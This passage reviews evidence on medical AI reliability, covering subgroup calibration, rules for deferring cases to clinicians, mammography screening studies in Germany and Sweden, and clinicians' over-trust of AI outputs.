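Separate calibration, which should have protected these groups, made coverage worse in all three. Zhong and colleagues' method makes fuller use of the calibration data and can fall back on the whole population's cut-off when a group is small. Its ranges were a third to nearly a half wider than those from a single calibration. (The abstract says that population-level calibration fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations. The results table shows too many successes for that to be right, so the count must include failures of separate calibration.)

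Better coverage in small groups usually requires wider ranges and larger sets. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a way to limit this increase without recording sensitive attributes such as race.

### Deciding which cases to pass on

A set with three diagnoses in it still leaves somebody to choose. *Deferral* makes this explicit, because the software answers some cases and passes the others to a clinician. The simplest rule defers whenever the model's confidence is low. A better one also considers whether the clinician is likely to do better, and defers if

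harm × P(model wrong) > harm × P(clinician wrong) + cost of the clinician's time

Suppose a mistake carries a penalty of 100 and using the clinician's time carries a penalty of 2. If the model has an 8% chance of being wrong, its expected penalty is 8. If the clinician has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected penalty for referring the case is 5 plus 2, or 7, so the case goes to the clinician. If the case is hard for the clinician too, with a 7% chance of error, the expected penalty for referring it rises to 9 and the model handles the case.

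Google DeepMind's CoDoC (2023) was an early and influential system of this kind. It learned from past cases with a known diagnosis, using the model's confidence score and the clinicians' opinion for each. On British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% when used with three of five commercial products. These results came from simulations on past cases. Because CoDoC relied on the model's confidence, it could accept a confident wrong score on an unfamiliar image instead of referring the case to a clinician.

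*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral with radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. Ordinary deferral between the two also reached 92.0%. When the system could also pass a case to a radiologist who could see the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

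That is a large gain, but little of it came from recognising unusual patients. A version given only the name of the finding, with no information about the image, did as well as any other. It had evidently learned which findings each reader was good at. The study also pooled the radiologists' answers into one, so it doesn't show how the rule would work with a particular doctor.

Whether deferral adds work depends on how the X-rays were read before. If radiologists read all of them, software that defers 38% of cases removes more than half of their reading. A clinic that had no radiologist and relied on the software would now need one for 380 of every 1,000 X-rays.

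The extra waiting may also fall mostly on one group. As with rejected images, the deferral rate can be modest overall but very high among, say, patients with implants. Deferral may still be best for them, since the alternative is a less reliable answer, but not if the specialist appointment is three months away. A hospital can check how each group fares by recording its deferral rates, waiting times and final diagnoses. Sun and colleagues give no deferral rates by patient group.

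### Deferral in breast screening

The largest body of evidence from real use comes from mammography. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, Vara MG, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. It gave no answer for the remaining 42% or so. If a radiologist called a highly suspicious examination normal, an alert prompted her to look again.

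Radiologists still read every examination, so this was a cautious form of deferral. After statistical adjustment, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged normal, so the comparison depends on how well the adjustment corrected for that. Vara employees were among the authors.

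The Swedish randomised trial MASAI provides stronger evidence for a related approach, which uses AI to determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the trial assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading and no increase in false positives.

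### Do clinicians trust the retained cases too much?

A doctor who knows that the software defers difficult cases may reasonably assume that its answers on the others are safe. If the software then fails to defer an unfamiliar patient and gives a confident wrong answer, she may be less likely to notice the error than if it had never deferred anything.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how 259 American clinicians responded when an AI gave wrong answers and when it declined to answer, which is called deferral. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray, and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The table covers the decisions on which the AI was wrong, plus a few on which it was right but the researchers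 withheld its answer to make the deferral imperfect.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians the wrong answers clearly did harm, which supports the worry about over-trust. Deferral prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed that they understood a deferral to be neutral, but they seem to have either taken it as a sign that the disease was absent or concentrated on the diseases for which the AI did give an answer. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably. The study was an online survey in which the cases without AI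 always came first.

The German screening study allows a more direct check, because the software also processed the examinations of women whose radiologists did not use it:

| Examinations tagged "normal" | At least one radiologist used the software | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

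Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. They found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the other group's rate.

This could be over-trust, but the evidence is weak. A gap of this size is close to what chance could produce, and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists who used the software also recalled slightly more of the women with a normal tag, whereas over-trust would be expected to make them recall fewer. Even if the tag did cause them to miss 16 cancers, they found 204 through the alerts.

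Eisemann and colleagues calculated that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations would have been missed. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* advises against using a negative AI result alone to rule out disease, partly because the software is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities.

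The table omits cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. These may appear later as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because they trusted the software too much, the rate should have been higher with AI.
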